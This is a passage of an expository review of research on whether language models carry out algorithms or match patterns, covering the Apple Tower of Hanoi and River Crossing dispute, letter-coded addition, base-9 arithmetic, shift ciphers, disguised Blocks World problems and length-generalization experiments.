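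To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping, whose solution the models were less likely to know. They again found no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode for this puzzle describes a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it reaches a dead end. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still has to find the solution, and writing out the search can take much longer than writing the solution. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether models can follow prescribed steps.

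o4-mini used Pushkin and Abbé's direct strategy for the same puzzle to solve most instances with 11 checkers of each colour, whereas the models Apple tested collapsed at four. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and an outside program helped o4-mini keep track of its progress. Still, a model's failure with a search procedure is weak evidence that it would fail with a direct one.

The Tower of Hanoi result is more reliable, and it suggests that the models struggle to execute a procedure they know. Shojaee and colleagues themselves describe the problem partly as a limit on executing steps, and on this point they agree with researchers who think models know the procedure but make mistakes carrying it out.

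### A joke with a correct objection in it

The most widely shared reply to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 10 June 2025), argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen would have listed it as first author if the site's rules had allowed it.

Lawsen's reply began as a joke, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having meant it as "obvious satire". According to the AI news site The Decoder, Lawsen found it "kind of scary" that so many people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it "an error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still circulating it as a real rebuttal. Lawsen has corrected some of the errors, including a formula for the length of the answers.

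One of the objections was still right. The first version of the Apple paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These have no solution, because six pairs need a boat that holds at least four. The Apple team counted every answer to them as a failure, even though the correct response is that the puzzle is impossible.

The revised version drops these cases, saying that the larger boat alters the structure of the puzzle, which indirectly concedes the point. It also replies that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, where a solution exists. This reply is good because rare slips can't explain those failures. A model that slipped on 1% of crossings would still complete an 11-step plan about 90% of the time.

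In one example of its thinking, Claude made a different kind of error. With only two pairs, it rejected safe crossings because it wrongly believed they would leave an actor with a rival's agent. It then accepted a plan that actually did this. Claude had restated the rule accurately but could not apply it reliably even once or twice. This looks more like a weak grasp of the rule than a rare lapse in a long calculation.

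Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions might have done more work than the simulator required. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

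### Room to write the answer

Lawsen's other main objection was that the solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes too many tokens to write out. The first version of the reply assumed that models would repeat the list of moves at every step, so the text would grow with the square of the number of moves. Models do not do this on large puzzles, as Lawsen now accepts.

At Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000, which doesn't. The Apple team has removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. However, an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, so the limit can't explain why the models collapsed at eight discs.

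Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models choose to stop. In one replication posted online, a model wrote that it would end its list "to avoid making this too long". On this view, the model has worked out the pattern and stops because the full list would run to hundreds of moves.

The Apple team replies that the models go wrong long before the end. With eight discs, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255, and with ten discs, around move 100 of 1,023. This is strong evidence that the models don't merely stop too soon, because a model that did would leave a list that was correct up to the point where it stopped.

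A different version of the objection still stands. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves. A reasoning model that does this has no written record of where the discs are, so it loses much of the benefit of thinking. This would explain both the early errors and the shrinking effort. Researchers could test it by sorting failed attempts by whether the model tracked the discs in writing. They could do this with Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which both expose their thinking text.

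### Removing the randomness

Some critics blamed the failures on random sampling. At each step a model normally picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes, so over a long answer it will occasionally pick a bad one. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at zero temperature, and it still collapsed. It did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, failing at eight discs, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal sampling. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks, where its success rate with normal sampling had been 44.1%.

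So unlucky sampling of words is not the main cause of the collapse. A network can also give the highest probability to a wrong answer, as o4-mini did on the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping.

The claim that randomness helps has weaker support. The Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of discs, and at zero temperature a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt. Repeating the test 25 times therefore adds little information. If DeepSeek-R1 normally solves the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time, a single answer would have about an 82% chance of being wrong even if randomness made no difference.

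### What early errors can show

Early errors are evidence against a shortage of space, but a constant rate of slips would also produce them. The Apple results do not fit a constant rate, however. For half of all attempts to go wrong by move 40, the model would have to slip on about 1.7% of moves. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. It would solve the seven-disc puzzle in 11% of attempts, whereas the models in the study solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take roughly 100 moves. The rate of slips must therefore be higher in larger puzzles, starting near the beginning.

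Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made an error before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that it applies its strategies inconsistently.

The comparison is informative because the shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10. Before the largest of the 12 discs can move, the other 11 have to go to the spare peg, and before the largest of those can move, the top 10 have to go to the destination peg, which is the 10-disc puzzle. A model following the shortest solution would write the same first 50 moves in both cases, and if it made errors at a constant rate, it would get equally far on average.

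Chance might still explain the difference. If each figure describes a single attempt and the error rate is the same for both, the 12-disc attempt will fail less than half as far in as the other about one time in three. If the figures are averages over 25 attempts, a difference that large would occur only about once in a hundred comparisons. The paper says that models "sometimes" fail in this way, so it is unclear how regular the effect is.

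If it is regular, the number of discs must change how the model handles otherwise identical moves. Claude may skip more of its working when it expects a longer answer, or the longer list of discs may interfere with its attention. It may also have learned separate methods for different sizes, which would better fit the view that models combine partial rules. The location of the first error can't show which of these explanations is right.

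### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also gave several models a 15-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, and asked for a Lua function that would print the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and admits to running too few trials for a reliable estimate.

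The Apple team replies that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one doesn't show whether a model can reason. They compare the puzzle test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to find out whether they understand the method.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking about different abilities. A model can copy the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi without being able to devise a new one. Even a copied program is a stored procedure, though the model may not be able to carry out its steps in its own text. Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula task better tests whether a model can devise a program, since it has no equally famous solution to copy.

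### Marcus and Chan

Marcus sees the Apple results as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He stresses that Claude solved fewer than 80% of seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs, although a computer can solve them easily and many programs for doing so are freely available.

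He also considers the objection that many people fail with eight discs. He answers that we build computers because people are unreliable at long, tedious tasks, and that an advanced AI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. He adds that people usually fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a model with gigabytes of it.

The argument about reliability is sound. If you need a correct list of 255 moves, an ordinary program is a much better choice than the models Apple tested. But the argument about memory confuses the model's stored weights with its working memory. The gigabytes hold the weights, which do not change as the model solves a puzzle. The model has to keep track of the discs through its written text and internal activity, and both can fail.

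There is also no evidence that eight discs lie outside the training range. The training data are not public, and any text with a 10-disc solution also contains the 8-disc one. The steep drop between seven and eight discs is consistent with either a boundary in the training data or a change in how the models approach long answers.

According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation group METR objects to the choice between real reasoning and memorization, and thinks both people and models mostly work somewhere in between. People catch a ball using learned shortcuts, without solving the equations for its flight. A learner may start with individual examples, then pick up superficial strategies, and finally arrive at broader rules.

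Chan interprets the shrinking effort as good judgement, because a model facing thousands of error-prone moves has reason to look for another method, such as writing a program. Chan also asks why people should judge a language model without tools when ordinary chatbots can already run code.

That is a reasonable way to assess what a system is useful for, but it does not show whether the model itself can carry out the algorithm, which is what the Apple team wanted to know. Good judgement would also better explain a refusal or a program than what the models often produced, which was a long list of moves with an error near the start.

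### Solving the puzzles in stages

If models fail because the answer is too long, they should do better when they write it in parts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of discs from three to ten.

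Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard, even though no request required a long answer. This counts against the idea that models cut back on tokens only because a full solution would take thousands of moves to write out.

In another version, two copies of Gemini took turns and could see each other's moves. This pair did worse and began to struggle with only four discs. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution. In this case, token use stayed high even when the pair failed.

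A difference in prompts may explain why these results seem to conflict with the million-move solution by Meyerson and colleagues. Their prompts included a strategy and the previous move, whereas Gemini had to work out what to do next from the middle of a puzzle. This is hard because the recursive procedure requires the player to remember which smaller stack they are moving and where it should go. Dividing the puzzle into stages shortens the answer but can remove this information.

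Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable cases of River Crossing. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, although the models Apple tested had failed to get three pairs across in a boat that size.

The 100-pair result is impressive mainly because Gemini had to keep repeating a routine for nearly 200 crossings without losing count. The routine itself is simple. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. Each round trip moves one more pair across, and repeating it solves the puzzle for 100 pairs in 197 crossings.

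A boat for three does not allow this routine, because it can carry only one complete pair. Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs in such a boat. These puzzles are much shorter than the one with 100 pairs, but they have few valid solutions and require careful planning. The results suggest that length alone does not explain Gemini's failures, since it could repeat an easy step many times but failed on shorter puzzles where the next step was hard to choose.

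### One move at a time

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models play the Tower of Hanoi move by move. A program carried out legal moves, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. The models could also see all their earlier moves, so they did not have to keep track of the discs themselves. Having to do so might have caused the failures in the Apple study.

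The models stopped solving the puzzle at fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They looped back to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves from there. At eight discs, they reused an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who moves at random. As the puzzles grew, the choices became less like either one. The models evidently still strongly favored certain moves, but these were increasingly the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that a model's success depends on whether its most probable pattern of moves is the solution. When it writes the solution in one go, it may also benefit from solutions it has memorized.

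This is evidence that tracking the discs was not the only obstacle, but the tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 without thinking, so they can't settle a dispute about reasoning models. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once. The models may also have looped because their input contained their own unproductive moves and they continued the pattern, as models did with wrong sums in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

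Su and colleagues used the original formula for the length of an answer from Lawsen's joke paper. The formula mistakenly assumes that the text grows with the square of the number of moves, but this did not affect their results because none of the answers reached their limit of 30,000 tokens.

### Newer models

By April 2026, researchers had extended the Apple experiments to later models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had five or more levels of difficulty. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

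GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, and Gemini 3 Pro got more than 70% right. Both remained stable on River Crossing as it grew harder, while the other models often collapsed from the second level onward. The best models had clearly improved on the puzzle where the models Apple tested had failed after the fewest moves.

The models ranked differently on the Tower of Hanoi. All six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it did well on other tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed often on other tasks, but it was also the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

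Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on fragile heuristics specific to each type of puzzle. They reason that a model using a real algorithm should lose accuracy gradually, and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But they observe that small errors at each step can build up and cause a sharp collapse on long puzzles. By their own account, an abrupt drop doesn't show which kind of method a model uses.

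The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their conclusion, since a general ability to follow procedures should help with all of them. But the puzzles differ in how much search they need, and the companies may have trained their models on different ones.

The study also doesn't settle the old question about output limits. It records a collapse when the model produces no complete, readable answer within its token budget. The researchers set the budgets high enough for the easier levels and did not raise them for the harder ones. GPT-5 Pro's collapse on the Tower of Hanoi could therefore mean that it lost track of the discs, ran out of tokens or declined to write out the moves. The results also don't give the number of discs at each level, so it is unclear whether the newer models got past the eight discs that stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

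## Tests that keep the rule and change the symbols

Researchers can also keep a problem the same size and change its symbols, for example by swapping the meanings of 2 and 3. The model should stay accurate if it adds by rule and fail if it recalls sums.

Unfamiliar symbols make a task harder even for someone who knows the rule, so a fall in accuracy on these tests is not necessarily a sign of memorization. Many researchers nevertheless treat any fall as one. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), for example, points out that models do much worse on logic puzzles when invented nouns replace familiar ones, and concludes that they learn only "what logic looks like".

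### Adding in letters

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit with a letter. In one of their ten codes, the digits 0 to 9 become *u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r* and *c*, so 347 + 285 becomes *ihy* + *arv*. The prompt lists the sums of single letters, explains how to add in columns and gives two worked examples. In the right-hand column, *y* + *v* = *da*, so you write *a* and carry *d*. In the next, *h* + *r* = *da*, and the carried *d* makes it *di*, so you write *i* and carry *d*. Finally, *i* + *a* = *v* and *v* + *d* = *e*. The answer is *eia*, or 632.

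The numbers in the study had up to 20 digits. The leading models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but far fewer in letters:

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
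| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching patterns. They report in the abstract that accuracy on sums written in letters is 7.5% or less, but this omits higher scores in their tables, including those of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, solved almost seven times as many of these sums as Llama-3.3-70B.

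The study also breaks down the results of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by number length. The table compares the model's accuracy when letters stand for digits with that of a hypothetical adder that gets each column of the sum right 75% of the time. For the adder, it uses the midpoint of each length range. The table's last column gives results for a code in which digits stand for other digits.

| Digits in each number | Ordinary sums | Letters | Adder with 75% step accuracy | Digits for other digits |
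|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1% | 55.4% | 56% | 1.3% |
| 4–6 | 79.0% | 24.3% | 24% | 0% |
| 7–9 | 73.6% | 9.4% | 10% | 0% |
| 10–12 | 72.3% | 3.7% | 4% | 0% |
| 13–16 | 68.4% | 1.9% | 2% | 0% |
| 18–20 | 60.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The match is close. A model that could only recall sums would get almost no correct answers in letters, even for short numbers. Qwen2.5-7B instead seems to follow the column method but make an error in about one column in four, a very high rate for a model with the table of sums in its prompt. The figures are unstable, however. In another breakdown from the same study, the model scores only 29% on the shortest lettered sums and almost zero on longer ones, and its overall score in letters was 0.6%.

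### The cost of translation

The prompt doesn't state that u means 0 or d means 1. The model can look up each pair of letters in a list of 55 sums, or it can work out the code, translate the numbers into digits, add them and translate the answer back. Both methods require work that ordinary addition doesn't. Such a lookup may also be hard for a model, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Samiei and colleagues asked it to choose among 40 nearly identical rules.

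A model that adds perfectly can still lose a lot of accuracy by mistranslating symbols. To add two ten-digit numbers, it has to translate 20 symbols into digits and about ten digits back into symbols. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all 30 right in 55% of problems. This is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56%, so that score doesn't show that the model lacks a rule for addition. Translation errors alone would explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.5% only if its accuracy per symbol were about 92%, which seems low for such a simple substitution.

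Replacing digits with letters may also change how a problem splits into tokens, since a tokenizer can merge several letters into one token. Replacing digits with other digits avoids this, because the problems split into tokens the same way as ordinary sums. Qwen2.5-7B still did far worse with the digit code than with letters, so unfamiliar tokens are not the main problem there. The digits' usual meanings probably interfere with their new ones. *Semantic Deception* (2025) similarly found that symbols with misleading meanings lower the accuracy of reasoning models on addition.

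This kind of interference could affect a person who knows how to add. Researchers could test whether the model has ignored the code by counting how many of its wrong answers are the correct ordinary sum of the printed digits. A model that tries to apply the code but makes mistakes should give that sum much less often.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Training on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums written in letters fell from 0.6% to zero. Training on lettered sums raised accuracy on those to 31% but reduced accuracy on ordinary sums to zero. If the model used one procedure for both, training on either should have improved its accuracy on the other. These results are stronger evidence of methods tied to particular symbols than the original fall in accuracy, but they aren't conclusive, because fine-tuning on one format can make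 a model worse at following instructions for another.

### Swapping the two numbers

Addition is commutative, meaning that A + B equals B + A. Yan and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule by counting how often they got A + B right but B + A wrong across 50,000 pairs of numbers. With the temperature at zero, this happened for 7,442 pairs (15%) in Qwen2.5-7B and 13,324 (27%) in Llama3.1-8B. The researchers present such failures as direct evidence that the models have not grasped the rule.

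However, a model that knew the rule but made random errors would fail this test about as often as these models did. Qwen2.5-7B gets 83% of ordinary sums right. If its errors on A + B were unrelated to its errors on B + A, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17). For Llama3.1-8B, which gets 43% of ordinary sums right, the figure would be 25%.

Repeated attempts are more informative. The researchers raised the temperature and looked for pairs that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other in all ten attempts, which random errors would almost never produce. Llama3.1-8B had six such pairs and Qwen2.5-7B had 151, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771, or 3.5% of all pairs.

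So the small Llama model's errors look like random slips, while the large model, though more accurate overall, consistently has trouble with certain sums in one order. The large model's errors resemble the recurring ones in Checkers Jumping and don't fit a column method with random slips.

### Addition in base 9

An earlier study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), changed the number base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 25 and 37, you first add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. You write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 63, compared with 62 in base 10.

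Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers step by step in five bases. They also checked that it could count in each base by asking which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Addition, no examples | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
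| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 mostly understood the instructions, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of its drop in performance. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is not obviously harder than base 8, so the difference suggests that familiarity matters.

However, 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied all the answers, and GPT-4 could therefore apply a general method once it had seen one in use. Wu and colleagues emphasize the gap that remains. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, since the models showed signs of both.

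Unlike renaming the symbols, switching to base 9 requires a different table of digit sums, although the column method's loop stays the same. Someone who memorized at school that 7 + 5 is 12 would also make mistakes in base 9. GPT-4 could have learned the loop and still fail because it keeps using its base-10 table.

### Common and rare ciphers

Shift ciphers allow a fairer comparison because all versions follow the same rule. You encode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and decode it by moving each letter back by the same number. "Cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of one and "ecv" with a shift of two.

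*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts for shift ciphers in C4, a collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain this, because 2 lies between 1 and 3. Tokenization can't explain it either, since all three shifts turn words into strings of letters that a tokenizer will split in unusual ways. GPT-4 had evidently learned to decode particular ciphers without learning the rule they share, or at least without being able to use it for other shifts.

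Its mistakes support this. Given the sentence "But this time, there may also be another reason" with a shift of eight, GPT-4 answered, "Say what you, think and then be silent." Someone who applied the rule carelessly would get a few letters wrong but would not produce an entirely different sentence.

Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was as English text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words, although the rule for shifting letters is the same for both. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to next-word training, which favours likely text even when the task has one correct answer.

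In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. o1 decoded ordinary sentences whose letters had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet about as well as those shifted 13. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

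o1 used many more thinking tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, as we would expect from a model that has practised some ciphers but can work through others by rule. Familiarity still affected its performance on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on shift ciphers also ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

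Models that depend on likely answers are hard to classify as either having a rule or lacking one. A model can decode most letters correctly and then write a more common word than the one they spell. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour likely text both when writing its reasoning and when choosing between lines of reasoning. This would be a systematic error in carrying out a rule, and repeated attempts might not remove it.

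### New numbers in old word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applies the same idea to school mathematics by turning word problems into templates whose names and numbers can change while the solution method stays the same. Yan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy drops when researchers change the numbers, rephrase the problem or add an irrelevant clause. These changes test different things. New numbers don't change the method but can make the arithmetic harder, while an irrelevant clause tests whether the model can decide which information to use.

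Familiar wording can also help. When Yan and colleagues put their sums into stories based on these templates, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 16-digit numbers rose from 68% to 80%. Both versions used the same kinds of numbers, so the lower score on bare sums was partly due to how the question was worded.

### Blocks World without blocks

Later results on planning favour the view that models learn a procedure. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro problems from Blocks World, along with versions that did not mention blocks, towers or a table. In those versions, the model rearranges a graph of nodes joined by arrows, so taking block 2 off block 49 becomes detaching node n2 from node n49. Both versions of a problem require the same sequence of moves.

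| How the problems get harder | Problems | Solved with blocks | Solved as graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blocks to collect | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 14 |
| More towers, more height and more blocks to collect | 33 | 16 | 14 |

Gemini solved 43 of 124 problems when they were described with blocks and 41 when they were described as graphs. Some plans were very long, including one of 1,284 moves in the graph version. Stored solutions can't explain this, because the researchers generated the towers at random, and the right moves depend on exactly where each block is.

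The failures look partly like slips in applying the rule. Gemini failed the easiest graph problem in the last group, which takes 22 moves, but solved others that take hundreds. It also solved some problems only in the blocks version and others only in the graph version. If it had lacked the rule for one version, it should have failed that version much more consistently. Its thinking grew by about 47 tokens per move in the plan, as expected if it worked through the moves one by one.

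The procedure is simple, however. To reach a block, you remove everything above it, and most of the problems consist of doing this for one tower after another. Gemini may also have recognized the disguised puzzle and translated it back into blocks. In Bohnet and colleagues' printed example, the nodes are n2 and n49 in the prompt but b2 and b49 in the model's answer, as in the version with blocks. This may be a printing inconsistency, or the two versions may have been less separate than the researchers intended. Even if Gemini translated the problem, it must then have been able to plan, so the results are still evidence against stored solutions.

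Bohnet and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Corrêa and colleagues obscured the names in standard planning problems. Leading models, including GPT-5, kept much of their ability. The two studies make it unlikely that today's best models depend on familiar words to plan, at least in puzzles with explicit rules.

### People find new symbols harder too

A fall in accuracy after the symbols change is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same change would affect a person. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) compares models with people on questions about six people and their relationships. The prompt lists every friend, enemy, parent and child, then asks something like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" Half of the questions ask for the person, and the other half ask for a formula such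 as friend(parent(amber)). In the abstract version, arbitrary letters replace the names and relationships, so Amber might become h and "friend" might become x.

The researchers tested 32 people and five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. When letters replaced English words, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% for people and from 95.1% to 79.7% for the models. The difference between these falls was not statistically significant. If people answered equal numbers of both kinds of question, their overall accuracy of 77% implies that their score with letters was closer to 69% than 74%, which would make the two falls almost the same size.

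This makes a moderate fall in accuracy weaker evidence that a model lacks the rule, since the people evidently understood what a parent's friend is. But each person answered only eight test questions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. People also had the most trouble writing formulas in letters, while the models had the most trouble finding the right person when letters replaced the names, so similar falls in accuracy may have different causes.

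The comparison also doesn't account for every failure. An 11- or 16-point fall is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 99.8% to 7.5% on addition. That fall is suspicious even if people would make some mistakes when adding in letters, but a fair test would give people the same table, the same 20-digit numbers and enough time.

### Which explanation fits a partial fall?

Researchers can separately measure most of the difficulties that new symbols add. To test translation, they could ask a model to turn letters into digits, add the digits, and turn the answer back into letters, each as a separate task. If the model did each part well but still failed the whole problem, translation alone would not explain the failure. Putting spaces between the letters would keep the tokenizer from merging them. Comparing a rare version of a task with a common one of equal difficulty, as McCoy and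 colleagues did with ciphers, separates the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of following the rule.

If a model's accuracy drops only partly when the symbols change, that is evidence that it does more than recall complete answers, because a model that only recalled them should fail almost every problem in new symbols. GPT-4 came close to failing that often on rare ciphers. A partial drop is weaker evidence against memorized fragments, since a model could have memorized how to look up an entry in a table and where to write a carry, and then applied these steps to letters.

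Narrow rules of thumb, such as those for a sum's last digit or rough size, depend on recognizing particular digits. If letters replace the digits, a model that relies on such rules in a single forward pass should no longer be able to apply them, unless it first translates the letters into digits internally. Without the rules, its wrong answers should no longer be close to the right one or have the right last digit. A model that follows the column method with occasional slips would still get most columns right.

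A model could also use both methods. It might add ordinary numbers inside the network, using rules tied to digits, and work through sums written in letters with a general procedure in its written text. This would explain why reasoning models lose less accuracy when the symbols change, and why o1 needed more tokens for a rare cipher. It would also mean that success with new symbols doesn't show how the model handles familiar ones, since it may use the general procedure only when it has no faster method.

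## Tests that train on short problems and score longer ones

Longer problems test whether a network can keep repeating the steps of a method beyond the lengths it trained on. This is the most direct behavioural test for an algorithm when researchers build the training set themselves. A network trained only on sums of up to 20 digits can't have stored the answers to 100-digit sums, so if it gets them right, it must have a method that works at both lengths. Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch.

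Failure on longer problems is harder to interpret. The network may be unable to represent the algorithm, meaning that no setting of its weights would carry it out. It may be able to represent the algorithm but learn something else in training. Or it may learn a method that works on short inputs and fails on longer ones, for instance because it never had to find a token so far back during training. GPT-3's failure outside its training range could have any of these causes. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) gives the more common interpretation, that such a failure shows the model has not learned the algorithm.

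### Parity and coin flips

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested language models on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. A simple algorithm solves it by starting at "even" and switching at every 1. The researchers fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. The models did very well within the training range and much worse beyond it, and the larger models were hardly better on the longer strings. The same happened with short programs that set variables to true or false.

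In another version, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, a model was perfect within that range and no better than guessing outside it. Unfamiliar lengths can't explain the failure, because the length never changed. Anil and colleagues infer that the model counts all the ones at once and then converts the total into an answer. In effect, it has a table with one entry for each total from 10 to 20.

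Fine-tuning models on written steps didn't fix their failure on longer problems. When inputs were longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which are the same as in a short problem. This suggests that they attended to the wrong tokens.

A LaMDA model with 128 billion weights did much better without any fine-tuning. The researchers rephrased parity as a series of coin flips and put a few short worked examples in the prompt, and the model could often follow the same steps through 20 flips. Part of the gain may come from the format, since the coin-flip problems number every step, which makes it easier to find the right place. But the result shows that a model that fails to extend a procedure after fine-tuning may still be able to do so when prompted, which weakens the inference from GPT-3's failure after fine-tuning on scratchpads.

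### Which algorithms are short for a transformer?

On some tasks, models trained on short problems also solve longer ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks these are from how hard each algorithm is to write in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Each line of a program needs at most one layer. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and they can't do arithmetic on positions. A program can check whether one token comes before another or move to the next token, but it can't find the middle of the input by halving its length.

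Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained on short problems will probably solve longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training problems but fails on longer ones.

Copying illustrates the prediction. Suppose a network has to copy "a c d b" and has written "a c" so far. It can find the c in the original and write the token after it, d. This rule works for any length as long as no token appears twice, and it takes only a short program. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 different tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly.

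Now suppose the string is "a b a a b" and the network has just written an a. The original has three a's, followed by b, a and b respectively, so the rule no longer determines the next token. The network has to count the tokens it has copied and find the same place in the original, which requires arithmetic on positions. Networks trained on strings with repeated tokens failed on longer ones. The leading models' trouble with long rows of identical checkers in Checkers Jumping looks like the same weakness.

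The prediction held for all seven tasks in the main experiments. The networks could handle inputs longer than those in training when counting, sorting, copying sequences without repeated tokens, and finding the most common symbol. They could not when copying sequences with repeated tokens, computing parity, or adding, and on the last two they were at chance with inputs only five tokens longer. However, seven tasks is a small sample, and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so "no short program" means that the researchers couldn't write one. They also can't predict how much longer the inputs can get before a network fails.

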